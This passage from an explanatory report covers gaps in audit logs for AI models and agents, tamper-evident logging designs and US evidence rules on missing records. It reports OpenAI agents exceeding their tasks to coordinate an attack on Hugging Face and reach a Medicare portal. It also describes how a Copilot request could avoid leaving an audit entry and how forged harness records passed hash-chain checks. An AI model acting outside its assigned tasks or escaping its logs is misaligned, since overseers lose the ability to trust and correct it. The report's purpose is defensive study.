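Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for a flaw that is harmless once fixed, but a gap in a log still matters after the fix because people go on relying on the old entries. Korman gives the example of healthcare organisations that use the log to meet legal requirements on access to patient data. They had nothing to install, but they needed to know that a missing entry from before August 2025 might be weak evidence that no access took place.

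Suppose a company suspects that an employee who left in June 2025 used Copilot to read a client list, but the log has no entry for it. If the log recorded 99% of such reads, a missing entry would be 100 times as probable if the employee had not read the list as if they had. But unlike a random fault, the fault in Copilot's logging let the employee avoid leaving an entry by asking Copilot not to link to the list. If the investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that an employee who read the list knew to do this, the probability of no entry given a read is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, and the ratio drops to about 9.

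### Why the fix could not restore the missing entries

Korman doesn't report any explanation from Microsoft, but the behaviour suggests a cause. Copilot had to read the file to summarise it, with or without a link. If leaving out the link also removed the entry, the software was probably building the entry from the references in Copilot's answer, not from the file access itself. If so, the field in each entry that Microsoft documents as referring to every resource Copilot accessed really contained the resources it cited. Alternatively, the request may have made Copilot fetch the file in a way the log didn't cover.

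Either way, the missing entries were never written. The fix changed how Copilot wrote new entries. To add the old ones, Microsoft would have needed another record of which files Copilot had read. The audit log has a separate kind of entry for files that people open themselves, but Copilot's reads don't produce one. Korman thinks that is correct, since the user never opened the file directly. But it meant that when the Copilot entry was missing, the log had no other record of the read.

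Some evidence may survive outside the log. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026) explains that Microsoft keeps copies of Copilot prompts in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where a company can collect them with eDiscovery, a search tool for legal cases and investigations. An investigator could look there for requests to summarise a file without linking to it. These messages might settle a dispute about one employee if the company still had them, but they wouldn't rebuild the log.

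heise online differs from Korman on a detail that matters here. It says the request produced an "empty log entry", whereas Korman says the log itself was empty. If there was an entry with no file in it, a company could list all such entries and check the conversations behind them. If there was no entry, it would have no list to start from. Korman ran the tests himself, so his version is probably the safer one to rely on. The chance to check has mostly passed anyway. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit entries for 180 days by default, so with that setting the last ones from before the fix expired around February 13, 2026.

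The audit log for OpenAI's API platform, which companies use to build software on its models, also had a gap. That log records administrative actions, such as creating an access key, and not what the models do. OpenAI (2026) reports that it split a large service into smaller ones in November 2025 and failed to set a value that one of them needed to publish audit entries. A second fault disrupted the monitoring that might have caught this, and OpenAI had no alarm for a fall in the number of entries. It discovered the problem on February 19, 2026, after a customer report, and fixed it in a little over two hours.

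The gap affected 18 kinds of event. OpenAI could reconstruct many of the missing entries from other data it held, but not the field that identified who had acted, including the account and the IP address, because it had stored those details nowhere else. For some kinds of event, it could recover only the latest change to each item. The rebuilt log can help show that someone created an access key, but it can never identify who did. OpenAI promised to notify affected customers when the recovery was complete, and is adding a second copy of the details about who acted.

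### Gaps that come back

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a gap that returned after a fix. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Datadog's researchers created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and searched the audit log. Four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged had left no entry:

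- changing how users sign in to the agent
- changing the agent's own activity logging
- sharing it with other people
- publishing a new version

Together, these gaps could have hidden an agent's conversations as well as changes to its settings. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users and switched off its conversation log. Microsoft's audit log records conversations only when the user has signed in, so the company would have had no record of the change or of what the agent told anyone afterwards.

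Datadog reported the problem on September 2, 2025, and in October all four kinds of change were appearing in the log. By November 13, two of them were missing again. In January 2026 one of those two appeared intermittently, and on March 2 Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog had also reported a fifth event. Microsoft replied that this event was logging as intended and changed the documentation to match.

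A company that tested its log only in October would have concluded that the log recorded all four. An investigator should therefore test more than once, and as close as possible to the date of the disputed action. Old copies of the documentation are also worth keeping, because the current version may describe a product that has changed.

In the unconfirmed report *Call ID missing from logs*, a customer of Vapi, whose software runs voice agents, writes that someone made a phone call using the agent on the customer's website. During the call, the agent sent a request to the customer's server, which recorded it at 11:59:11, and the caller confirmed having spoken to the agent. But the call never appeared in Vapi's list, and the usual end-of-call report never arrived. The customer may have overlooked the call, for example by searching the wrong account. If the report is right, though, even the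 company that carries an assistant's calls can lack a record of one, and the best evidence may be on a server that the assistant contacted during the call.

### What audit logs leave out by design

Other gaps are deliberate. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft's audit log records metadata, such as the user and the time, but not the text of prompts or responses. Prompts can contain confidential or personal information that most administrators have no reason to read. If the log included it, an attacker who took over an administrator's account could collect it all. For the same reasons, the log leaves out the subject lines and contents of emails.

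These are good reasons, and people with the right permissions can still get the text through eDiscovery. But the log alone can't show why Copilot acted. It might show that Copilot read a patient's file at 10:02 during a conversation with a receptionist, but the receptionist's request is in a separate system with its own retention period. Microsoft says in another guide that the entries don't identify the device, which makes it harder to tell whether the receptionist or someone else using their account typed the request.

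Some logs record nothing until the customer sets them up. Microsoft's audit log can cover AI apps from other companies, but only if the customer turns on pay-as-you-go billing, which charges by the number of entries. A company that never turned it on would find no entries for those apps, however much its staff used them.

Microsoft can also hold entries that a search misses, because many companies copy their logs into a separate security system and search only there. Graslie (2026), in *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You*, warns that Copilot entries go missing from this copy without notice if the company hasn't subscribed to one particular feed. Another commonly used table covers only about 40% of the audit log's activity by default, and the data doesn't show that the rest is missing. If a search of the copy finds nothing, investigators should repeat it in the original log before treating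 the absence as evidence.

### Claude Cowork

In March 2026, Anthropic warned companies on its help page that its audit logs, data exports and Compliance API did not include activity in Claude Cowork, an assistant that carries out tasks with a user's files and online services. Companies use the Compliance API to retrieve records of their staff's use of Claude. Cowork's conversation history was stored on each user's computer. Anthropic advised companies that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

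That is now partly out of date. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta in which companies on the Enterprise plan can retrieve the prompts, responses and tool activity from each Cowork session, along with the user's verified identity. These records are close to the session transcript an investigator would want, and because they come from Anthropic's servers, an employee can't alter them by editing files on their own computer.

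According to Anthropic's current documentation, the Compliance API returns only the most recent 30 days of sessions, or less if the company has set a shorter retention period. When Cowork runs on the user's computer, the conversation history also stays there, and administrators can't manage or delete it centrally. Anthropic's app doesn't encrypt these conversations, so anyone who can use the employee's account could probably read or delete them. After 30 days, if the company hasn't saved its own copy, the best remaining record may be on the computer of the person whose conduct is in question.

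Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists the Enterprise plan and Anthropic's developer platform as eligible for the API, but not the cheaper Team plan. Team customers can use an event stream that sends a record of each tool call to a system they choose. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that this stream sends nothing until an administrator sets a destination. Even then, it leaves out prompts, responses and tool inputs by default.

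Unlike most of the logs described so far, the stream does record whether the user approved each tool action, the user rejected it, or Cowork went ahead under permissions it already had. It also gives all the events that follow from one prompt a shared identifier. An investigator could use these fields to distinguish an email the user approved from one Cowork sent without asking, and to trace either back to the prompt that led to it.

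| Record | What it leaves out | Where to look instead |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's audit log | Text of prompts and responses | The user's mailbox, through eDiscovery |
| Microsoft's audit log, for other companies' AI apps | Everything, until the customer turns on billing | The app's provider |
| Claude's audit log export | Titles and text of chats | A separate data export |
| Cowork's event stream | Everything, until an administrator sets a destination, and then message text by default | The Compliance API (Enterprise) or the user's computer |
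| Compliance API, for Cowork | Sessions more than 30 days old | The company's own copies or the user's computer |

An investigator has to find out what Cowork was recording on the date of the disputed action. A company that searches the Compliance API today for a Cowork session from March 2026 will find nothing, regardless of what Cowork did that month.

### How common such gaps are

These cases can't show how often audit logs miss an assistant's actions. To notice a missing entry, someone has to know from another source that the action happened. Korman knew because he had just asked Copilot for the summary, and Datadog's researchers knew because they had changed the settings. The cases leave out any gap that nobody has tested for or that nobody has reported.

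Microsoft may get more scrutiny than its competitors because it publishes detailed lists of what it logs and many security companies build products on those logs, so it isn't fair to conclude from two cases that its logs are worse. To estimate how often log entries are missing, researchers would have to carry out the same known actions in a range of products, chosen without regard to past complaints, and count the missing entries.

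### What fuller records allow, and how long discovery takes

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had much richer records for investigating OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts containing each agent's actions and full written reasoning.

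With these, they could establish that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They could also trace instructions from one agent to another. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. The reasoning showed that agents had joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. They couldn't have learned any of this from a log that contained only times and account names.

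Even so, the records were incomplete. The agents had also communicated in other places, and the investigators' data missed a small part of the activity. Some timestamps were reconstructions. Many agents stopped early on July 12, and the investigators couldn't find out why. Because of the spoofed tool calls mentioned earlier, some transcripts showed a different command from the one that ran.

There was too much material for anyone to read in the time available, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Until their third visit, they also mistook an agent's name in the messages for a stage of a project. OpenAI set the scope, supplied the data and could redact the report, although it provided broader sets of transcripts after they pointed out limitations in the earlier ones. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important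 to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

OpenAI had records of the agents' activity, but the right people didn't see them in time. Its timeline begins on May 12, 2026, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an incident on July 5 didn't know about the board. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation.

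The attack began on July 11, and OpenAI determined on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and found that they had already been revoked.

In another case, discovery took longer. One of OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it in August, at least 32 days later (June 30 to August 1). After the same delay, Android's access history would have deleted the entry for a phone assistant's action, whether it keeps entries for seven days or 30. A Cowork session would no longer be available through the Compliance API. Microsoft's audit log keeps entries for 180 days by default, and Anthropic's export covers the same period,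 so both would still cover June, but neither would contain the text of prompts or replies.

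## What secure logging can and cannot prove

Most of the records described so far are ordinary files or database tables, so whoever controls the phone, computer or server that holds them can usually change them. Secure logging, now standard advice for AI agents, makes such changes detectable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tamper-evident logging to companies that deploy agents, and Microsoft has made it a goal for Windows. These methods are good at showing that nobody has changed an entry, but they can't show that the log includes every action.

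### Hash chains

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || entry_i)

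H is the hash function, h_(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous entry, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end.

A toy hash function makes this easy to check by hand. We represent each call by the last three digits of the number dialled. Starting from 0, we get each new hash by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding those digits, and keeping the last three digits of the result.

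| Entry | Digits | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clinic | 123 | 7 × 0 + 123 = 123 | 123 |
| 2. Garage | 456 | 7 × 123 + 456 = 1,317 | 317 |
| 3. Restaurant | 742 | 7 × 317 + 742 = 2,961 | 961 |
| 4. Pharmacy | 508 | 7 × 961 + 508 = 7,235 | 235 |

Suppose someone changes entry 3 to a different restaurant, whose number ends in 655. A checker who recalculates the hash gets 7 × 317 + 655 = 2,874, which is shortened to 874. The stored hash is 961, so the check fails. If the forger also replaces 961 with 874, the check fails at entry 4, where the calculation now gives 626 instead of 235.

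But a forger who controls the device can replace that hash too. The altered chain is then consistent, and only someone who already knew that the last hash was 235 can detect the change. Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If the forger removes entry 4, the log ends at 961 and every remaining check passes.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a test of a recorder for AI agents on a log of 10,000 events. With only a hash chain, the recorder detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed them at the last event because no later hash depended on that event.

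The remedy is to keep the latest hash somewhere the forger can't reach, such as a second device or a timestamping service. One hash is enough for the whole log, since anyone who has 235 can use it to check all four entries.

Another option is to calculate each hash with a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that such a chain revealed the tampering in all 500 trials. Those trials were five attacks repeated 100 times each, and the repetition adds little because a forger without the key can't produce valid hashes. The deletion test removed an entry from the middle of the log, so it doesn't show whether the chain would reveal a deletion from the end. If the assistant's own software calculates the hashes, anyone who takes over that software can probably get the key.

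### Keys that the recorder erases

In the late 1990s, Bellare and Yee, and Schneier and Kelsey, worked out how to limit the damage when an intruder gets the key. The recorder starts with a secret key and gives a copy to someone trustworthy. It uses the key to calculate a tag for entry 1, hashes the key to make the next key, and erases the old one. It repeats these steps for every later entry.

Hashing can't practically be reversed, so an intruder who breaks in after entry 3 finds key 4 but can't work back to keys 1, 2 and 3. Without those keys, they can't alter the first three entries and give them valid tags. The person with the first key can derive all the others and check every tag. The method fails if a copy of an old key survives, for example in a backup.

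Cryptographers call this property forward integrity. It depends on the recorder logging accurately until an attacker takes over, and it doesn't protect anything logged afterward. That condition is reasonable for a phone that someone hacks at 10:30, but not in a dispute about an assistant whose own software keeps the log, because that software could have been writing false entries from the start. An attacker can also delete the last few entries and stop the log, as if the recorder had crashed, so the checker still needs to know how many entries there should be.

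### Merkle trees

To prove that a hash chain contains a particular entry, the logger has to supply everything between that entry and a hash the checker trusts. For a log of 80 million events, the proof could take 800 MB. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log that needed only 3 KB for the same proof. It uses a Merkle tree, in which the logger hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left.

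With the four calls above, the recorder would combine the clinic's hash with the garage's, and the restaurant's with the pharmacy's. It would then hash those two results together to get the root. To prove that the restaurant call is in the log, the recorder would supply that entry, the pharmacy's hash and the combined hash of the first two calls. The checker would recalculate the root from these and compare it with a trusted copy.

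Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. At 32 bytes per hash, that is about 640 bytes.

The restaurant could therefore check its own call without seeing the others. The recorder should add random data to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, the restaurant could guess a phone number, hash it and see whether the result matched another entry's hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each entry with its own key, so an operator can show an auditor selected entries without revealing the rest.

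Crosby and Wallach designed their tree so that a logger can also prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. Such a proof can expose a logger that shows one version of the log to the user and another to the clinic, but only if someone compares the roots. If the logger's operator knows that nobody will check a particular root, they can tamper with the entries that only that root protects.

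Their design also lets the logger delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it removed nothing else. A phone could therefore delete the text of messages early to protect privacy and still prove that its list of actions was intact. This takes little computing power, since the prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009, far more than an assistant would produce.

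### The exposure window

A hash stored elsewhere protects the entries written before it was sent, but not the ones written afterwards. Suppose an assistant takes one action a minute and the recorder sends its latest hash off the phone every ten minutes. Someone who takes over the phone just before the 10:10 hash goes out can delete or rewrite up to ten entries, including a call to the clinic at 10:02. They can then rebuild the chain from the 10:00 hash and send a new hash that matches, so a later check would find nothing wrong.

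Sending hashes more often shortens this window but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of posting hashes to Ethereum, a public blockchain, and to a cheaper network built on top of it. They assumed one event a second. The third column recalculates the window for an assistant that acts once a minute:

| Events between hashes | Window at one event a second | Window at one action a minute | Ethereum, per 100,000 events | Cheaper network, per 100,000 events |
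|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10 minutes | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 100 minutes | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 17 hours | $689 | $0.23 |

A recorder that waits for a fixed number of events before sending a hash leaves the entries of a rarely active assistant exposed to tampering for hours, so a phone should send its hashes at fixed time intervals. At one action a minute, 100,000 actions take about 69 days, so even a hash every ten actions would cost about 33 cents a day on the cheaper network, though the price varies with network fees.

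Most users wouldn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think one is worth using when the two sides haven't agreed in advance on a third party they both trust. Otherwise, a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler.

Storing a hash elsewhere makes a loss detectable, but the user needs a copy of the log itself to recover the entries. If someone wipes the phone, the 10:00 hash shows that a log existed but not what was in it.

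### Why a valid log can still be incomplete

If an assistant calls the clinic and no software records the call, checking the log's hashes and proofs will not reveal the omission. Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that this limit applies to every method of protecting an assistant's own log.

The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the assistant sends emails a and b, both with the user's approval. In the second, it also sends email c without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, and so are its signatures, its hash chain and any hashes stored elsewhere. Any rule for reading the log must therefore give the same verdict on both. A verdict that the user approved every email would be wrong in the second history, and a verdict that at least one email was unapproved would be wrong in the first. The only verdict that is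 correct in both is that this log doesn't show whether the user approved every email.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the limit in practice in *Hearsay*. They studied harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and usually writes the session transcript. They added a hash chain to the records written by the coding assistant aider, then made aider write false ones. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check.

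They also found a gap that nobody had planted. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, the harness SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the refusal. Unrecorded refusals, some of them for other reasons, affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5. A hash chain wouldn't have revealed these gaps or the Copilot flaw, because the missing entries were never written.

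Close reading also misses many alterations and wrongly flags some unaltered records. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals as altered. Human readers, judging in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

Tamper evidence from a hash chain is most useful when the phone already logs nearly all calls, as the likelihood ratio from the clinic example shows. Suppose the phone fails to log 2% of calls, and someone deletes 5% of the entries it does write. If the assistant made the call, the probability of finding no entry is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069, and the ratio is about 14.5. With a hash chain that reveals every deletion, the ratio for a missing entry in an intact log rises to 50 (1 / 0.02). But if the phone fails to log 20% of calls, the same chain raises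 the ratio only from about 4.2 to 5.

### Designs that deal with unlogged actions

There are several ways to make omissions less likely or easier to notice:

| Design | What it adds | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the intention, act, then record the result | A crash leaves an unfinished entry instead of nothing | Two entries per action, and a short wait before acting | Software that bypasses the recorder leaves neither entry |
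| Number every action | A gap in the numbers reveals a missing entry | Recipients may learn how busy the assistant is | An action may have no number, or the last few may be missing |
| Put the recorder on the only way out | The assistant can't act without passing it | Someone has to find and close every other route | One route may still be open |
| Get a signed receipt from the recipient | The assistant can't forge the evidence | Every recipient has to support receipts | The recipient may not issue one, or the assistant may discard it |
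| Compare independent logs | Each log can reveal gaps in the other | Access to both logs, and rules for matching entries | Both logs may miss the same action |

Android adds an AppFunctions request to its access history only after the function has run, so a crash can leave the request out. The first design would help with this. Suppose a recorder writes "about to move the appointment" at 10:02:04 and the assistant crashes a second later. The entry doesn't show whether the appointment moved, but the user knows to ask the clinic.

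The recorder also needs a rule for when it can't write the first entry. It can block the action, which keeps the log complete but could stop an urgent call because the phone's storage is full. Or it can let the action go ahead, as Android's call log does when a write fails. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) raises the related question of whether a log stays complete under heavy load. A reasonable compromise would be to block payments and messages if the recorder fails, but never emergency calls.

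Sequence numbers can reveal that a log entry was never written only if the assistant's software assigns each number before writing the entry. A database numbers a row only when it stores it, so an entry that was never stored leaves no gap. If the clinic's app receives a request numbered 42 and the assistant's log goes from 41 to 43, the log has lost or left out an entry. A separate count for each recipient would keep the clinic from learning how many other businesses the assistant had contacted. Ordinary phone calls have no obvious place for such a number.

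For the third design, Dai and colleagues ran the harness in a closed environment where every outside connection had to pass through a logging program. No other connection succeeded in any of 84 runs. This would be much harder on a phone, where an assistant might use the mobile line, the internet or another app, and a recorder on the phone can't capture calls that the provider's servers place. On Android, though, Telecom handles all calls over the phone's own line, so it could record which app requested each one.

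A recorder in this position can also prevent actions. Zhao suggests that the mail gateway, the server every outgoing email must pass through, check for the user's approval before delivering anything.

With signed receipts, the clinic's booking system would send back a message such as "Appointment moved to Thursday, request 42" with a digital signature. The assistant couldn't forge the receipt without the clinic's signing key, and couldn't discard it if it went directly to the user. But few clinics are likely to offer this, so a missing receipt usually wouldn't be evidence that the assistant failed to move the appointment. A confirmation by text message is a weaker substitute that many businesses can already provide.

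### Comparing independent logs

Dai and colleagues tested the last design most thoroughly. They kept a second log outside the harness that recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. They then compared it with the harness's own log. The harness failed to record any item that appears only in the outside log, and an item that appears only in the harness's log may be fabricated.

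In the strictest test, the matching rules were fixed before the runs with GPT-5.5 began. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. Its check for invented items raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, but its check for omissions flagged 15 of those same records because SWE-agent's tool calls were missing.

However, the comparison rules need care because they can flag unaltered records. In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions set in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these flags had a harmless cause. A run's last tool result never goes back to the model, so it never reached the part of the outside log that holds the model's messages. Further exceptions reduced the 37 flagged records to one, but the researchers wrote some of those exceptions after seeing the records.

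An attacker who knew the rules also added genuine sentences copied from elsewhere in the record. All 35 additions passed, because the check tested only whether the outside log contained each sentence. After a one-line change let each logged sentence match only once, all 50 of the attacker's attempts failed.

The outside log can also be wrong. In another test, a program changed a failed result into a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's log, so the log also contained the false result. The list of programs that had run, with their exit codes, still showed the failure in all 11 runs with a failure to hide. A log of an assistant's messages should therefore be paired with a log of the effects of those messages.

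Relying on an outside log requires trusting whoever keeps it. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the model's provider had also stored its own copies of the 708 model calls, and every copy matched the researchers' log exactly. An operator who rewrote the outside log couldn't have changed the provider's copies.

Zhao works through an invented case in which a company claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that an agent sent outside the company in March. The agent, an approval server and the mail gateway each kept a log. For one email, all three logs matched. For another, the agent's log contained only a confirmation in its own chat window, and the approval server had no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the company's claim.

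Two more emails could not be decided. The server had lost its log for the hour of one of them. The other appeared in the gateway's log but not the agent's, and a person might have sent it from the account they shared with the agent. With phone calls, too, a single call that is in the carrier's record but missing from the phone's log proves that the log is incomplete, but no number of matching calls can prove that it is complete unless the carrier's record covers every route the assistant could have used.

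Even a complete and tamper-evident log may lack a detail needed to establish what the assistant did. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for AI agents requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields include the requested action without details such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum and still not show which clinic the assistant emailed.

### Measured costs and protected hardware

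Bindschaedler and colleagues' full recorder typically took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder was preparing a hash to send to the blockchain. At 200 actions a day, a month of entries would take about 3.1 MB. These figures come from a prototype tested on one computer, mostly with simulated activity, but they are so small that time and storage are poor reasons to leave out tamper evidence.

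The comparison method also needs fairly little storage. Dai and colleagues' outside log had to hold only about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, although their version stored 2.78 times as much because it kept every copy of files that two harnesses rewrote at each step.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say they don't promise a complete log, since an action that bypasses their recorder leaves no entry. They suggest that protected hardware could help. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, shields the code inside it from the operating system and even from the machine's owner. The hardware can also issue a signed statement identifying the code it is running, a process called remote attestation.

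With an ordinary recorder, an auditor has to trust that the operator didn't switch it off or replace it. With remote attestation, the auditor could check that the recorder was running a published version of its code, but the assistant could still take actions that never reach the recorder. To force those actions through the recorder, the protected area could also hold something the assistant needs in order to act, such as the password for the clinic's app.

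Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work, so their 48-microsecond figure doesn't include it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also lists hardware-backed action logs as a gap. It calls adapting the hardware to language models a significant engineering challenge, partly because the models need so much memory. Protecting only the recorder would probably be easier because it is a much smaller program.

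Protected hardware can be breached too. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) uses it for private audits and links the audit transcript with a hash chain, but warns that attackers can extract secrets by measuring a processor's timing or power use. Crosby and Wallach write that logs which rely on trusted hardware have to withstand someone with complete physical access to it. In a dispute about a phone, the owner could have that access.

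### Android's Intrusion Logging

Android already has one log that people can't easily erase. Google launched Intrusion Logging in May 2026 as an optional part of Advanced Protection Mode, a set of security features for people at high risk of attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google developed the log with Amnesty International and Reporters Without Borders to help investigators find spyware.

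The phone encrypts the log and uploads it to Google's servers. Google's *Log your Android device activity with Advanced Protection* says the company can't read the log, keeps it for 12 months, and doesn't let anyone delete it sooner, even by closing the account. Wiping the phone therefore doesn't destroy entries it has already uploaded.

However, the phone uploads its logs only once a day by default, according to Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026). Gillies and Carthy-Wilmot, who tested the feature on a Pixel 10 Pro, warn in *Android Intrusion Logs* that a download may be missing the most recent 12 to 24 hours. An intruder who could erase entries from the phone before they were uploaded might remove the records of up to 1,440 actions, at one action a minute.

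In any case, the log isn't designed to cover assistants' actions. Android Developers' *SecurityLog* lists more than 40 kinds of security event, including app installations, unlocking attempts and the start of an app's process. None is for a phone call, a message, an AppFunctions request or an assistant's action. Intrusion Logging also records internet connections and address lookups, with the name of the app responsible. For the appointment at 10:02, it might contain the following:

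| How the assistant acted | What the log might contain |
|---|---|
| Called over the phone's own line | The assistant's app starting or connecting to its provider, but no call |
| Used the clinic's app | The clinic's app starting and connecting to its server |
| Had the provider's server call the clinic | The assistant's app connecting to its provider |

Each of these entries has other possible causes. Apps often connect in the background, and an app that is already running doesn't start again.

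The lock and unlock events may be more useful, because they help show whether someone was handling the phone. Suppose the phone was locked from 9:50 to 10:30 and the clinic's app contacted its server at 10:02. The user probably wasn't using the app on the phone, so the remaining explanations are the assistant and the app's own background activity. An examiner would first need to test whether the assistant can use the app while the phone is locked. The evidence is weaker for phone calls, since people may be able to dial from a locked phone by voice or through a headset.

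Missing entries in this log also need careful interpretation. Google says the phone may write events less often during very heavy activity. Android's list includes a shutdown event, but Gillies and Carthy-Wilmot found that shutdowns left no trace, so an examiner would have to infer from a gap that the phone was off. The log may also omit lookups by an app that uses its own encrypted lookup service, as Chrome can.

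Turning on Intrusion Logging just to keep track of an assistant puts the user's privacy at risk. The log can reveal which websites someone visited in Chrome's Incognito mode, and Google warns that the law may require users to hand over the decrypted data. The user also can't delete the log. Yet someone who suspects that their assistant never rang the clinic might learn only that its app was connected to the internet at 10:02.

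## How courts and regulators treat device records and missing entries

The patient might sue over the missed appointment, claiming that the assistant never called the clinic, while the assistant's provider says it did. In a US federal court, the Federal Rules of Evidence determine which records the judge or jury may consider. Many states have similar rules, but small claims courts usually relax them, and a dispute over one appointment would more likely end up there. The rules matter more when an assistant's mistake is expensive, such as sending a large payment to the wrong person.

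### Using a missing entry to prove that nothing happened

Courts normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records. According to Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the information must come from someone with knowledge, at or near the time of the event, and the business must make and keep such records as a regular practice. A custodian or another qualified witness must confirm this, in person or by certificate.

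Rule 803(7) extends the business records exception to missing entries. vLex's *§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records* gives the example of a stolen rental car. To prove the theft, the prosecution has to show that no customer had rented the car at the time, and a witness can testify that a search of the company's computer found no rental. The rule's drafters reasoned that if a record would ordinarily include something, a missing entry is satisfactory evidence that it did not happen.

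The rule therefore depends on what the business's records normally cover. Under the federal text in govinfo (2011), the party must be using the missing entry to prove that the matter did not occur, and the business must regularly have kept a record of matters of that kind. North Carolina's version, in UNC School of Government's *Absence of Records [Rule 803(7)]*, requires a record that was regularly "made and preserved", so it explicitly covers retention.

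For the missing call to the clinic, the facts to prove would be roughly these:

| Fact | Possible proof | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|
| The log regularly records calls made by this route | Test calls on the same software version, or testimony from whoever runs the log | The party relying on the gap |
| An entry from that morning would still exist | An older surviving entry from the same account | The party relying on the gap |
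| The log has no entry for the call | A search by time as well as by number | The party relying on the gap |
| Someone deleted the entry, or the log is otherwise untrustworthy | Deletion events, or evidence of who could edit the log | The party opposing it |

The last row reflects a rule change. Under the 2011 text, a business record qualified only if nothing about its source or preparation indicated that it was untrustworthy, but the text didn't specify who had to prove this. The current wording puts the burden on the opponent, so if the patient relies on a gap in the carrier's records, the provider has to give a reason to distrust those records.

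The requirement in the first row is the hardest to meet if nobody knows how the assistant placed the call. A carrier can testify that it records every call from the patient's line, but that doesn't help if the provider's server dialled. The patient would do better to demand a search of the provider's outgoing call log. If the provider regularly logs those calls and has no entry for the clinic, it can hardly argue that its own log is untrustworthy.

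Even when both sides accept a record, they may disagree about its gaps. Quimbee's *United States v. Muñoz-Franco* describes a bank fraud case in which the defendants conceded that the minutes of the bank's meetings were business records, but objected when the prosecution relied on what the minutes left out. A bank vice-president testified about how he took notes and prepared the minutes. An engineer who knows when a system does and doesn't write a log entry could give similar testimony about an assistant's logs.

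A personal phone's call log is less clearly a business record, but the hearsay rule may not apply to it anyway. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a process. The same argument seems to hold for a row that Android writes automatically, though the patient would still have to prove coverage.

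It is also easier to get the gap admitted as evidence than to win with it. The existing standard for facts like those in the table is that they be more likely true than not, and Furman's committee, which advises on changes to the federal rules, has proposed writing that standard into the rules. A judge could decide that a log recording 80% of calls is regular enough and admit the gap, even though a missing entry would then be only about five times as likely if there was no call as if there was one. The jury would have to decide how much weight to give the gap.

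### Showing that a record is genuine

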